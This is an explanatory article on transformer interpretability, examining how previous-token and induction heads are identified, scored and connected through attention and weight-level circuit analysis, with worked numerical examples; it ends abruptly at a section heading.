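# Previous-token heads and induction heads: the evidence that they are specialised

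## What the two heads are said to do, and what would have to be shown

Transformers, the neural networks behind language models such as those in ChatGPT and Claude, contain attention heads, which are small components that move information from one place in a text to another. A large model has more than a thousand of them. Researchers describe two kinds in particular in trained models. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it.

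Previous-token heads and induction heads form during training, which adjusts the random numbers that every head starts with. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an induction head as an ordinary attention head that has learned a particular mechanism. Giving a head either name is therefore a claim about what it has learned, and that claim has to be checked. Checking it is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Induction heads are the recurring case study in Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey of that field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

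### From text to a prediction

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. The tokeniser usually gives a common word its own token and splits rarer words into pieces. For example, it splits "Dursley", the surname of Harry Potter's relatives, into "D", "urs" and "ley".

At every position, the model predicts which token comes next. It computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising one token's logit raises its probability and lowers all the others. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats,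 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, to reduce the average loss.

The residual stream connects the tokens to the logits. At each position, the model keeps a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which starts out as a code for the token at that position. Each layer in turn reads the vector and adds something to it. A standard layer has an attention part, in which several heads work in parallel, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which processes the vector at each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the resulting vector.

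A single head does this. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

To decide how much position $i$ draws from position $j$ (which must be $i$ itself or somewhere earlier), the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax across all the available positions:

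$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The numbers $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. For each position they add up to 1, and "the head attends to position $j$" means only that $A_{ij}$ is large. The head adds its output to the residual stream at position $i$.

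Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this computation has two separate parts. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which they call the QK circuit, determine where the head attends. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, the OV circuit, determine what the head writes once it attends there. Much of the later argument about specialisation depends on the two circuits having different weights, which training can set in different ways.

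### One name, token by token

Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley", which is split into the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley". Some paragraphs later, the tokens "Mr" and "D" appear again, and the model has to predict the next one, which should be "urs".

The previous-token head is in an early layer. At every position, whether or not anything in the text repeats, it attends to the token one place back and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. The vector at the first "urs" then encodes both that the current token is "urs" and that the previous token was "D".

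The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "D", its query encodes "D". Its keys come mostly from the records that the previous-token head left, and very little from the tokens themselves. The query therefore matches the key at the first "urs", where the record is "D". The head attends to "urs", its OV circuit copies that token's identity into the residual stream at the second "D", and the logit for "urs" goes up. If the text continues with "urs", the same steps at the new position lead to "ley", which completes the name.

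The induction head attends to the token after the earlier "D", not to the "D" itself. It can do this only because an earlier head has moved information about "D" forward by one position. Elhage and colleagues call this shift the central trick. When a later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output, this is called K-composition.

The shift is also why one ordinary layer is not enough. A head in the first layer scores each pair of positions using only the two tokens at those positions and the distance between them. At that stage, the position of the first "urs" carries no information about the "D" before it, so a query for "D" cannot match there.

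When the current token has not appeared before, an induction head must still attend somewhere, because its attention weights have to add up to 1. According to Elhage and colleagues, it attends to the first token of the text, whose value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing. Strong attention therefore does not guarantee a large effect.

After "A B ... A", an induction head should raise the probability of B, whatever tokens A and B are. A head can give the same answer on many ordinary texts without following this general rule. For example, some tokenisers have a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front of it but split the name into "R" and "alph" where there is no space. A head in a one-layer model can learn to attend from "R" back to "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This looks like induction, but it relies on a fact about one name, stored in the weights, and would fail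 on a name that wasn't in the training data. Studies therefore often test heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no such stored fact can help.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the word "induction" comes from an analogy with inductive reasoning: B followed A last time, so B will probably follow A again.

### Five questions inside one claim

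People who call these heads specialised may mean several things, and the evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The claim comes apart into five questions:

1. Where does the head attend?
2. What does it write once it attends there?
3. Does the model rely on it?
4. Does the induction head depend on the previous-token head?
5. Does the head do little else?

Where a head attends does not tell us what it writes, because the QK and OV circuits have separate weights. A head could attend to exactly the right "urs" and then lower its logit, or write something that only a later layer can use. In practice, researchers often use attention as a proxy for both matching and copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for instance, counts a head as an induction head if its average attention to the right token is above 0.3. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) states that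 identifying an induction head should in principle mean showing both matching and copying, but then uses the attention score as a proxy. That may be a good way to find candidates, but it does not test the copying.

Even if the head writes the right thing, the model may not rely on it. Every head and MLP layer contributes to the final logits, so "urs" may also be boosted by three other heads that copy, or by a statistic about which tokens tend to follow "D". A later component may also cancel what the head wrote. The natural test is ablation, which means removing the head's output and measuring the damage. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing that damage with the damage from removing randomly chosen components of the same size, since removing any part of a network may hurt it a little. Ablation may also show no effect when the model does use the head, because another head can do the same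 job. A large effect doesn't necessarily mean that the head does the whole job either. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to account for.

Showing that removing either head hurts the model badly does not show that the induction head needs the previous-token head. Knowing the previous token is useful for many things besides induction, such as putting split words back together, so the two heads could matter for unrelated reasons. Induction can also work without a previous-token head. In models that store each token's position in the residual stream, an earlier head can attend from the second "D" back to the first "D" and copy its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there. Olsson and colleagues call this the "pointer-arithmetic"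 mechanism. Such an induction head would attend to the same token and copy it just as well, so observing its behaviour cannot establish that a previous-token head is involved. To show dependence, an experiment has to test the connection between the two heads, either by reading it in the weights or by breaking it while leaving the rest of the model alone.

The remaining question is whether the head does little else, which is what many people first take "specialised" to mean. A head with several jobs can pass all the tests so far, because each test starts from a task the researcher has already chosen. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Earlier work had studied one of the model's heads for its part in computing the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the same head also links the two parts of a year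 (the tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". It is not an induction head, but in both of these extra jobs it attends from one token to the token just before it, so anyone who had tested it only on split words could easily have classified it as a previous-token head.

Barez and colleagues measure this kind of narrowness, which they call specificity. They intervene on the head and divide the effect on the behaviour of interest by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours. The result depends on the choice of controls, and a head can look very specific because they leave out something else it does.

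A previous-token head may attend very narrowly and still be a general-purpose part, because any later component can read its output. Showing that such a head always attends one token back therefore does not show that it exists to serve induction, and it would be unsurprising if only the first were true.

### The larger claim about in-context learning

All five questions are about particular heads and a particular kind of copying. Olsson and colleagues also discussed a bolder hypothesis, that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. The two claims are often made together but are better considered separately.

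"In-context learning" has two meanings. In the more familiar one, a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, say some English words with their French translations, and the model carries on with the task without any further training. The other meaning is broader and simply describes a pattern in the loss: models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start, because they have more to go on. Olsson and colleagues use the broader meaning, and they measure it with a deliberately simple score:

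$$\text{in-context learning score} = \text{loss at the 50th token} - \text{loss at the 500th token},$$

averaged over many texts. (They write the difference in both orders; this way round, a larger number means more benefit from context.) To take invented figures, if the average loss were 3.2 nats at the 50th token and 2.9 at the 500th, the score would be 0.3 nats, which means that the model gives the correct token roughly 35% more probability at the later position. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, as the paper says. By the 50th token the language and the type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token stretch.

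The score is a difference, so it does not change when a model improves by the same amount at both positions. It also reflects everything that makes later tokens easier to predict, from repeated names to information about the topic, so a high score does not by itself show that the model is copying.

One could answer yes to all five questions and still reject the larger claim, because induction heads may do exactly what their name suggests while exact repetition explains only a modest part of what makes later tokens predictable. The hypothesis avoids this problem by assuming that the heads in large models also work on loose matches, completing "A* B* ... A" with B where A* only resembles A, and B* resembles B. A word and its translation could match in this way. But this is somewhat at odds with the idea that the heads do little else. The more kinds of matching an induction head performs, the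 more in-context learning it can account for, and the less obvious it is that it has one narrow job. Whether loose matching is the same job or a second one depends partly on how we describe it.

### The two founding studies

Most of the vocabulary above comes from two papers by overlapping teams at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers with zero, one or two layers, no MLPs, and typically 12 heads in each attention layer. Leaving out the MLPs makes the models unrealistic but much easier to analyse. Once the attention patterns are held fixed, the logits depend linearly on the tokens, so a researcher can multiply the weight matrices together to work out what each path through the model does. Their detailed analysis of induction heads covers a single two-layer model.

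Olsson and colleagues went for breadth. They followed 34 models through training, in four series:

| Series | Layers | MLP layers? | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | 1 to 6 | No | 12 heads per layer |
| Small, with MLPs | 1 to 6 | Yes | 12 heads per layer |
| Full-scale | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 | Yes | 13 million, 42 million, 200 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters |
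| "Smeared key" | 1 and 2 | As in the small models | Altered so that a single layer can form induction heads; an unaltered control for each |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and these counts leave out the ones that encode the tokens. The team also trained another set of the small models on a different dataset made up only of books. They saved 200 snapshots of each small model over about 10 billion tokens of training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, so they could follow how heads form in much finer detail in the small models. They trained each model once, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so agreement between the models is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between 34 independent experiments would be.

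Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier paper had used "induction head" loosely, for several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. When they moved to larger models, they defined the term by behaviour alone, because weights are much harder to read once MLP layers are present. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

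Defining induction heads as heads that attend to the continuation and copy it makes the term usable in a model of any size. It also means that finding induction heads do this cannot count as a discovery, because it is true by definition. Any discovery would be that trained models contain heads that clearly meet the definition while most of their other heads do not. Heads meet it to varying degrees, so the result depends a good deal on the scoring method.

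## Scoring heads by where they attend and what they copy

Olsson and colleagues had several thousand heads to classify, too many to inspect one by one, so they devised three scores that require only running the model. They fed it text, recorded what each head did, and computed each head's scores from that record, averaging over 10 examples.

### The three scores

The previous-token score is the simplest. The researchers average a head's attention from each position $i$ to position $i-1$ over a passage of the kind the model trained on. A head that always attends one token back scores 1.

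The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones. The sequence appears four times in a row, after a special token that marks the start of the text. The score is a head's average attention from each repeated token to whatever followed that token earlier.

The copying score takes more steps:

1. Run the model on 25 random tokens, this time without repeating them.
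2. Take the vector that the head adds to the residual stream and convert it straight into logits, skipping every later layer.
3. Subtract the average from these logits, since adding the same amount to all of them would not change any probability.
4. Replace every negative number with zero (an operation called ReLU), so that only increases count.
5. Divide the increase for the attended token by the increase for all the tokens in the sample.

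The team gives the range of this ratio as 0 to 0.5 and rescales it to run from −1 to 1. A head that raises only the logit of the token it attends to scores 1, and a head that raises only the logits of other tokens scores −1. Because of step 4, a head that strongly lowers the attended token's logit and a head that leaves it unchanged can both score −1, so a very negative score does not by itself show that a head suppresses the token it attends to.

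The copying score depends on a head's OV circuit, and the other two depend on its QK circuit. In small attention-only models, the copying and prefix-matching scores agree well with measures calculated from the weights alone.

### An induction score worked by hand

With four copies of a sequence, a token in the last copy has three earlier occurrences, and a head may divide its attention among three correct targets. Two copies are easier to reason about. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use two copies of 1,000 common tokens. If $N$ is the length of one copy and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, their induction score is

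$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \cdots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}.$$

Each position $i$ in the second copy, except the last, contributes its attention to position $i-N+1$.

Take $N = 5$ and the text A B C D E A B C D E. The sum runs over positions 6 to 9, and the target is always four positions back. With invented attention values:

| Position $i$ | Token | Target position | Token at the target | Attention |
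|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | 2 | B | 0.9 |
| 7 | B | 3 | C | 0.8 |
| 8 | C | 4 | D | 0.6 |
| 9 | D | 5 | E | 0.9 |

The four values add up to 3.2, so the score is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. The sum leaves out position 10 because the token after the first E is the A at position 6, which belongs to the second copy.

A perfect previous-token head scores 0 on this text. So does a head that attends from the second B to the first B, because it is one position short of the target. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the available positions scores about 0.14, because there are so few of them. With $N = 1{,}000$, the same head scores only about 0.0007, so a score of 0.1 is far above what even attention gives on the long text but below it on the short one.

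The formula is a safer guide to the target than a description in words, where it is also easy to be off by one position. Olsson and colleagues describe the target in one place as the token that induction would suggest comes next, which agrees with the formula, but elsewhere as a token that came before the earlier occurrence of the current one. When the current token is B, that would be A rather than C. A September 2022 correction to the paper changed the wording in the wrong direction.

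### Why the tokens are random

As the "Ralph" example showed, a head can imitate induction by relying on what it learned in training about which tokens go together. Such heads are common. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models copy tokens from earlier in the text to places where those tokens are likely to come next.

Random tokens prevent the model from relying on which words usually go together, because B is no more likely to follow A than any other token is until the model has read the sequence once. When A appears again, the model can predict B only by using the earlier A. Elhage and colleagues call this probably the hardest test one can give an induction head. The heads they had identified on a paragraph of Harry Potter passed it on a random sequence repeated three times.

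A single random draw may still put "blue" just before "sky" by chance, but averaging over many draws corrects for this. In a related experiment on which token a model predicts after a repeat, Bajaj and colleagues averaged over 5,000 shuffles of the same 500 words.

Using random tokens does not rule out a head that simply attends a fixed distance back. When a 25-token sequence repeats, the target is always 24 positions back, counting only the nearest repeat. A head that always attended 24 positions back, whatever the tokens were, would therefore score highly as an induction head. It is hard to see why training would produce such a head, and repeating the test with a few different sequence lengths would detect it.

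The test can also be too strict. Olsson and colleagues mention that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of tokens. A head that did induction only on surnames, for example, would score poorly on a random mixture of tokens. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high score about whether a head can do induction.

### How clearly the scores pick out heads

An induction head must both match and copy, but a head could in principle do only one. Olsson and colleagues found that heads scoring above zero for prefix matching are more likely than other heads to score above zero for copying, and that the link is strongest among the heads that match best. They describe the scores as a continuum in which a clear subset of heads is far above chance.

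The separation is clearer in their small models than in the full-scale ones. Their largest models, with more than 16 layers, contain a few heads that score high on prefix matching but negative on copying. The team's definition of an induction head excludes these, but a researcher who measured only attention would include them.

In a report included in the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum applied the same definition to publicly available models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. He found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. His two examples are head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. He used a long passage of Harry Potter with its first paragraph repeated. In both heads, almost every token in the repeat attends to the token that followed it in the original paragraph.

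Other people trained these models, with different code and data, so the heads are not a quirk of Anthropic's models. But Lieberum's short report names two heads, gives no scores, and uses English text for its main illustration, where word statistics could help with prediction. It gives little evidence about how many such heads there are or how sharply they differ from the rest.

### Heads at rest

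Heads very commonly attend to the first token when there is no match, which complicates any score that uses raw attention.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found something similar in BERT, a Google model that reads a whole passage at once and fills in missing words. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. In one head, direct objects usually attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. The team suspected that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply. To check, they calculated how much BERT's loss would change if attention to the separator changed slightly, and found almost no effect from layer 5 on.

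One remedy, used by Elhage and colleagues, is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the position it points to. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, where the value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a matching token, where it has length 2. In the raw pattern, the first token looks nine times as important as the matching token. After weighting, the first token scores 0.09 and the matching token scores 0.2. The weighted score still measures only how much the head moves from each position, so it doesn't distinguish copying from suppression.

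Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, takes another approach and compares a head's attention to the target with a baseline for other positions. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. In each one, random tokens A and B appear together somewhere in the text, A appears again at the end, and Xu measures the attention from the final A to B. The selectivity ratio is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)},$$

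where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of targets. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its ratio is at least 50. The bar for previous-token heads is 100, because their ratios run much higher, and previous-token attention must also be the head's strongest pattern.

With 256 tokens and one target, the formula makes a ratio of 50 equal to about 20% of a head's attention and a ratio of 100 equal to about 39%, and no ratio can exceed 255. Yet Xu reports a previous-token ratio of 27,776 in one model and roughly 98 million in another. The divisor must have been smaller than the formula implies. It was probably the head's own average attention to the other positions, which Xu uses in a separate analysis of a smaller model. The two thresholds would then correspond to roughly 16% and 28% of a head's attention, and the ratio would rise steeply as that share approached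 100%. The enormous figures would mean only that these heads attend almost entirely to the previous token, which is still striking but does not make one head thousands of times more specialised than another.

Resting heads are the majority in some models. At a threshold of 30 times the baseline, Xu labels 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 78% of those in OLMo 1B as first-token heads. (Both are openly available models with about a billion parameters.) Giving each head a single label would hide some induction heads. One head in the smaller Pythia 410M has a first-token ratio of 287 and an induction ratio of 124, so its label would be "first-token", although Xu's ablations show that induction depends on it. Xu therefore screens every head for induction separately, whatever its strongest pattern.

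To find out how large a ratio could arise by chance, Xu also calculated it for random target positions, 500 times for each model. A ratio of 2 was already above the 99th percentile of these chance results in every model. The counts below follow from the percentages that Xu gives for heads above that percentile:

| Model | Heads | Above the 99th percentile of chance | Induction ratio of 50 or more |
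|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | about 71 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | about 33 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | about 12 | 3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | about 70 | 4 |

If no head favoured the induction target, about 1% of heads would pass the chance test, but in Pythia 1B a quarter do. So a few heads attend to the target very strongly, and a much larger group attends to it slightly more than chance would predict. The number of induction heads counted therefore depends on the threshold, more in some models than in others. Lowering it from 50 to 30 doubles the count in Pythia 1B from three to six but adds no heads in OLMoE. Xu chose 50 because removing all the heads above it in Pythia 410M abolished induction there, so the threshold is not independent of the ablation result for that model.

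The labels are reasonably stable. Xu repeated the classification at five positions in the text in a 124-million-parameter model, and seven of nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five.

Bajaj and colleagues scored the heads of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found, in sharp contrast, that most heads in a model score about the same. In the versions without instruction tuning, the average scores were 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.45 for Gemma-2-9b and 0.54 for Mistral-7B, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.14. Taken at face value, the typical head in Llama puts a third of its attention on one particular token out of more than a thousand, when an even spread would put less than 0.1% there.

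These figures are hard to reconcile with Xu's handful of sharp heads, or with the large number of heads that attend mostly to the first token. The models are bigger and come from other families, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A fixed cut-off can also be risky, since the 0.3 used in *Copy-Paste Language Models* would include most of the heads in Llama on these figures. Ranking the heads within one model seems safer than comparing raw scores between studies.

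### Whether attention explains anything

Researchers had noticed heads that attend one token away well before anyone described induction heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French. They called a head positional if its strongest attention fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice the token just before or after. In every such head, the strongest attention weight averaged more than 0.8. Clark and colleagues examined all 144 heads in BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one, which BERT can do because it reads in both directions.

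Heads that attend to a neighbouring token therefore appear in models with quite different tasks, and this finding is about as well supported as any in this area. The function of these heads is less clear, because the same attention pattern often fits both a positional and a grammatical description. Comparing a head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance helps to separate the two. Clark and colleagues found that the best head in BERT for linking a modifying noun to the noun it modifies was right 70.4% of the time, while always choosing the next word would be right 70.2% of the time, so the head's accuracy is little evidence that it tracks grammar. For linking "the" or "a" to its noun, the best head was right 94.3% of the time and the best fixed distance only 51.7%, so position cannot fully explain that result.

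In the same year, a dispute began over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that it largely doesn't. Working mostly with text classifiers, they found that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered, such as how much the prediction changes when a word changes slightly. They could also replace a model's attention pattern with a very different one and get practically the same prediction. For example, if a model classifies a movie review as negative whether it attends to "waste" or to "was", its attention to "waste" explains very little about the prediction.

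In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the first result convincing but not the second. Jain and Wallace had searched for a new attention pattern for each text, without requiring that any one model could produce them all. Such a search can easily succeed when the classifier reduces 179 words to a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

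Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that some of the classifiers hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, forcing the model to attend equally to every word lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is not surprising that a different attention pattern could leave the prediction unchanged. On tasks where attention did help, they used the learned attention weights in a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered, and the alternatives did not work as well.

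The argument continued for years. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that by 2022 some researchers had concluded that the answer depends heavily on the task, which seems right. Both of the 2019 papers asked which input words explain a prediction, and drew their conclusions from models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. The claim that a head attends to a certain token and copies it is more modest, and the copying score tests part of it directly. But the central objection still applies, because a head can have a perfectly regular pattern without the model's answer depending on it.

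*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. Attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. These figures don't support the natural guess that models fail because they attend to the wrong part of the instruction, though averaging over all the heads could hide a difference in a few of them. Still, the paper is right to treat attention as a sign of where information can flow, not of whether the model uses it.

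Elhage and colleagues raise a further problem with previous-token heads in their discussion of the dispute. An induction head's attention pattern is informative by itself, because the head attends to "urs" and the model predicts "urs". A previous-token head attends one step back on every text, and nothing in that pattern points to induction. Its contribution to induction appears only in where a head in a later layer attends. Someone who had only the patterns could explain many of the model's predictions correctly and still completely misunderstand what the previous-token head was doing.

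Measuring how the prediction responds to small changes, a kind of measure Jain and Wallace used for comparison, would not necessarily help either. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on "urs", a slight change to the key for "urs" barely changes that attention. The calculation then assigns almost no importance to the "D" before "urs", even though the head attends to "urs" only because of that "D".

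## Reading the connection between the heads from the weights

In a small enough model, we can see from the weights why an induction head attends to "urs". Elhage and colleagues multiplied together the weights along the path from the first "D", through the previous-token head, to the induction head's keys. For the one model they analysed, this is the most direct evidence that the two heads work together.

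### Why one layer is not enough

As the Dursley example showed, a first-layer head scores a position without any information about the token before it. Compare the texts A B C A and C B C A. An induction head at the final A should attend to B in the first text, where B followed an A. It has no reason to do so in the second, where B followed a C. But the B is the same token at the same distance in both texts, so a first-layer head has to give it the same score. Other heads in that layer cannot help, because they all read the residual stream before any of them has written to it. (Olsson and colleagues got around this by building one-layer models whose keys already contain part of the previous key.)

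That argument concerns a single head. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a result about whole one-layer transformers. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits in each number. A one-layer transformer that solves the task on texts of length $n$ must satisfy

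$$h \times m \times p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed while $p$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, $f_1, \ldots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ and wants to know the bit at that place in the list. If only Alice may send anything, she needs at least $k$ bits, since she doesn't know which one Bob wants. Now interleave their information in one text,

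$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \cdots e_k\, f_k\, ?$$

where Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. The correct output at the final "?" is the token that followed the earlier "?", which is exactly the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at that position is a weighted average over the text, and the contribution of $f_i$ does not depend on its neighbour $e_i$. Alice can therefore add up her tokens' contributions without knowing $i^*$, and send Bob the totals in a message of roughly $hmp$ bits. Bob adds his own and reads off the answer. Since no message shorter than $k$ bits can work, $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$, which is about half the length of the text. A second layer breaks the argument because the first layer can combine each $f_i$ with the $e_i$ before it.

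This bound on size is rather loose for real models. For a one-layer model with 12 heads, a residual stream of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, the product is about 147,000. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained read at most 2,048 tokens, so the theorem does not rule out induction in their one-layer model. The theorem allows the transformer to apply any function to the final vector, so a large one could pack the entire text into that vector and look up the answer there. An attention-only language model has no such function, only one matrix that converts the vector to logits. The comparison of A B C A with C B C A better explains why induction heads don't appear in ordinary one-layer models. The theorem also shows that induction by brute force in one layer takes a much larger model than induction with two layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers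 by hand, cites this bound as the reason its own induction heads need more than one layer.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs can perform induction. In its construction, the first head uses only position and the second uses only the content of the tokens, so two completely specialised heads are enough. Whether training produces such a pair is an empirical question.

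### Multiplying out the path

The scoring formula for a head uses $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only as a product, and its output uses $W_O$ and $W_V$ only as a product. It is therefore convenient to define

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d}$. In the first layer, $x_j$ is just the code for the token at $j$, so $x_j = W_E t_j$. Here $t_j$ is the token's one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and $W_E$ is the matrix that turns one-hot vectors into codes. The score is then $t_i^\top (W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E)\, t_j$. The matrix in brackets is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, or 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000.

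A head in the second layer reads a residual stream to which the first layer has already added its output:

$$x_j = W_E t_j + \sum_h \sum_k A^h_{jk}\, W^h_{OV} W_E t_k.$$

Here $h$ runs over the first-layer heads and $k$ over the positions each head can attend to. With 12 heads in the first layer, $x_j$ is the sum of the token's own code and one contribution from each head, which makes 13 parts. The query side also has 13 parts, so the score expands into 169 terms. Each term is a separate route by which information can affect where the head attends.

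One of these terms is enough to produce induction. Take the token's own code on the query side and the previous-token head's contribution on the key side. If that head puts all its attention one place back, its sum over $k$ reduces to $t_{j-1}$, and the term is

$$t_i^\top\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, W_E.$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$, which no first-layer head can do. Elhage and colleagues write it as $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$. Here $\mathrm{Id}$ means that no information moves on the query side, $A^{\text{prev}}$ means that information on the key side moves according to the previous-token head's attention pattern, and $W$ determines how the two sides combine into a score. If $W$ gives large values when the two tokens are the same, the head will attend to the token that followed an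 earlier occurrence of the current token.

The identity of the token at $j$ does not appear in this term and matters only afterwards, when the OV circuit copies it.

The expansion leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Most of this step can be absorbed into the weights, but a scale factor that varies by position remains, and it makes routes through different layers hard to compare.

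### A worked example

Let the vocabulary be A, B and C, with one-hot vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The text is A B C A, after a start token whose vector is all zeros. (Without a start token, the previous-token head at the first A could attend only to that A, and would wrongly record that an A came before it.) Give the residual stream six numbers, three for the current token and three for a record of the previous one. In blocks of three, the weights are

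$$W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK} W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the 3 × 3 identity matrix. The previous-token head copies a token from the first block at one position to the second block at the next. The induction head compares the first block at the current position with the second block everywhere else. The product has the identity in its top left corner, so $W = I$, and the score is 1 when the tokens match and 0 when they don't.

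| Position | Token | Current-token block | Record of the previous token | Score from the final A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

B has the largest score. After the softmax, its lead of 1 gives it only 40% of the attention, and the other four positions share the rest. If the weights in $W_{QK}$ are five times as large, B gets 97%. An OV circuit that copies the first block then raises the logit for B.

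Without the previous-token head, the induction head would have to compare current tokens directly. The final A would then match the first A and itself, and B would score 0.

Trained models seem to use a similar arrangement. In a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his group repeatedly found induction heads in its own two-layer attention-only models. The previous-token head's OV matrix copied token information into a new part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK matrix converted it back to the usual encoding for comparison. This K-composition dominated the induction head's QK circuit.

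### Measuring how strongly two heads connect

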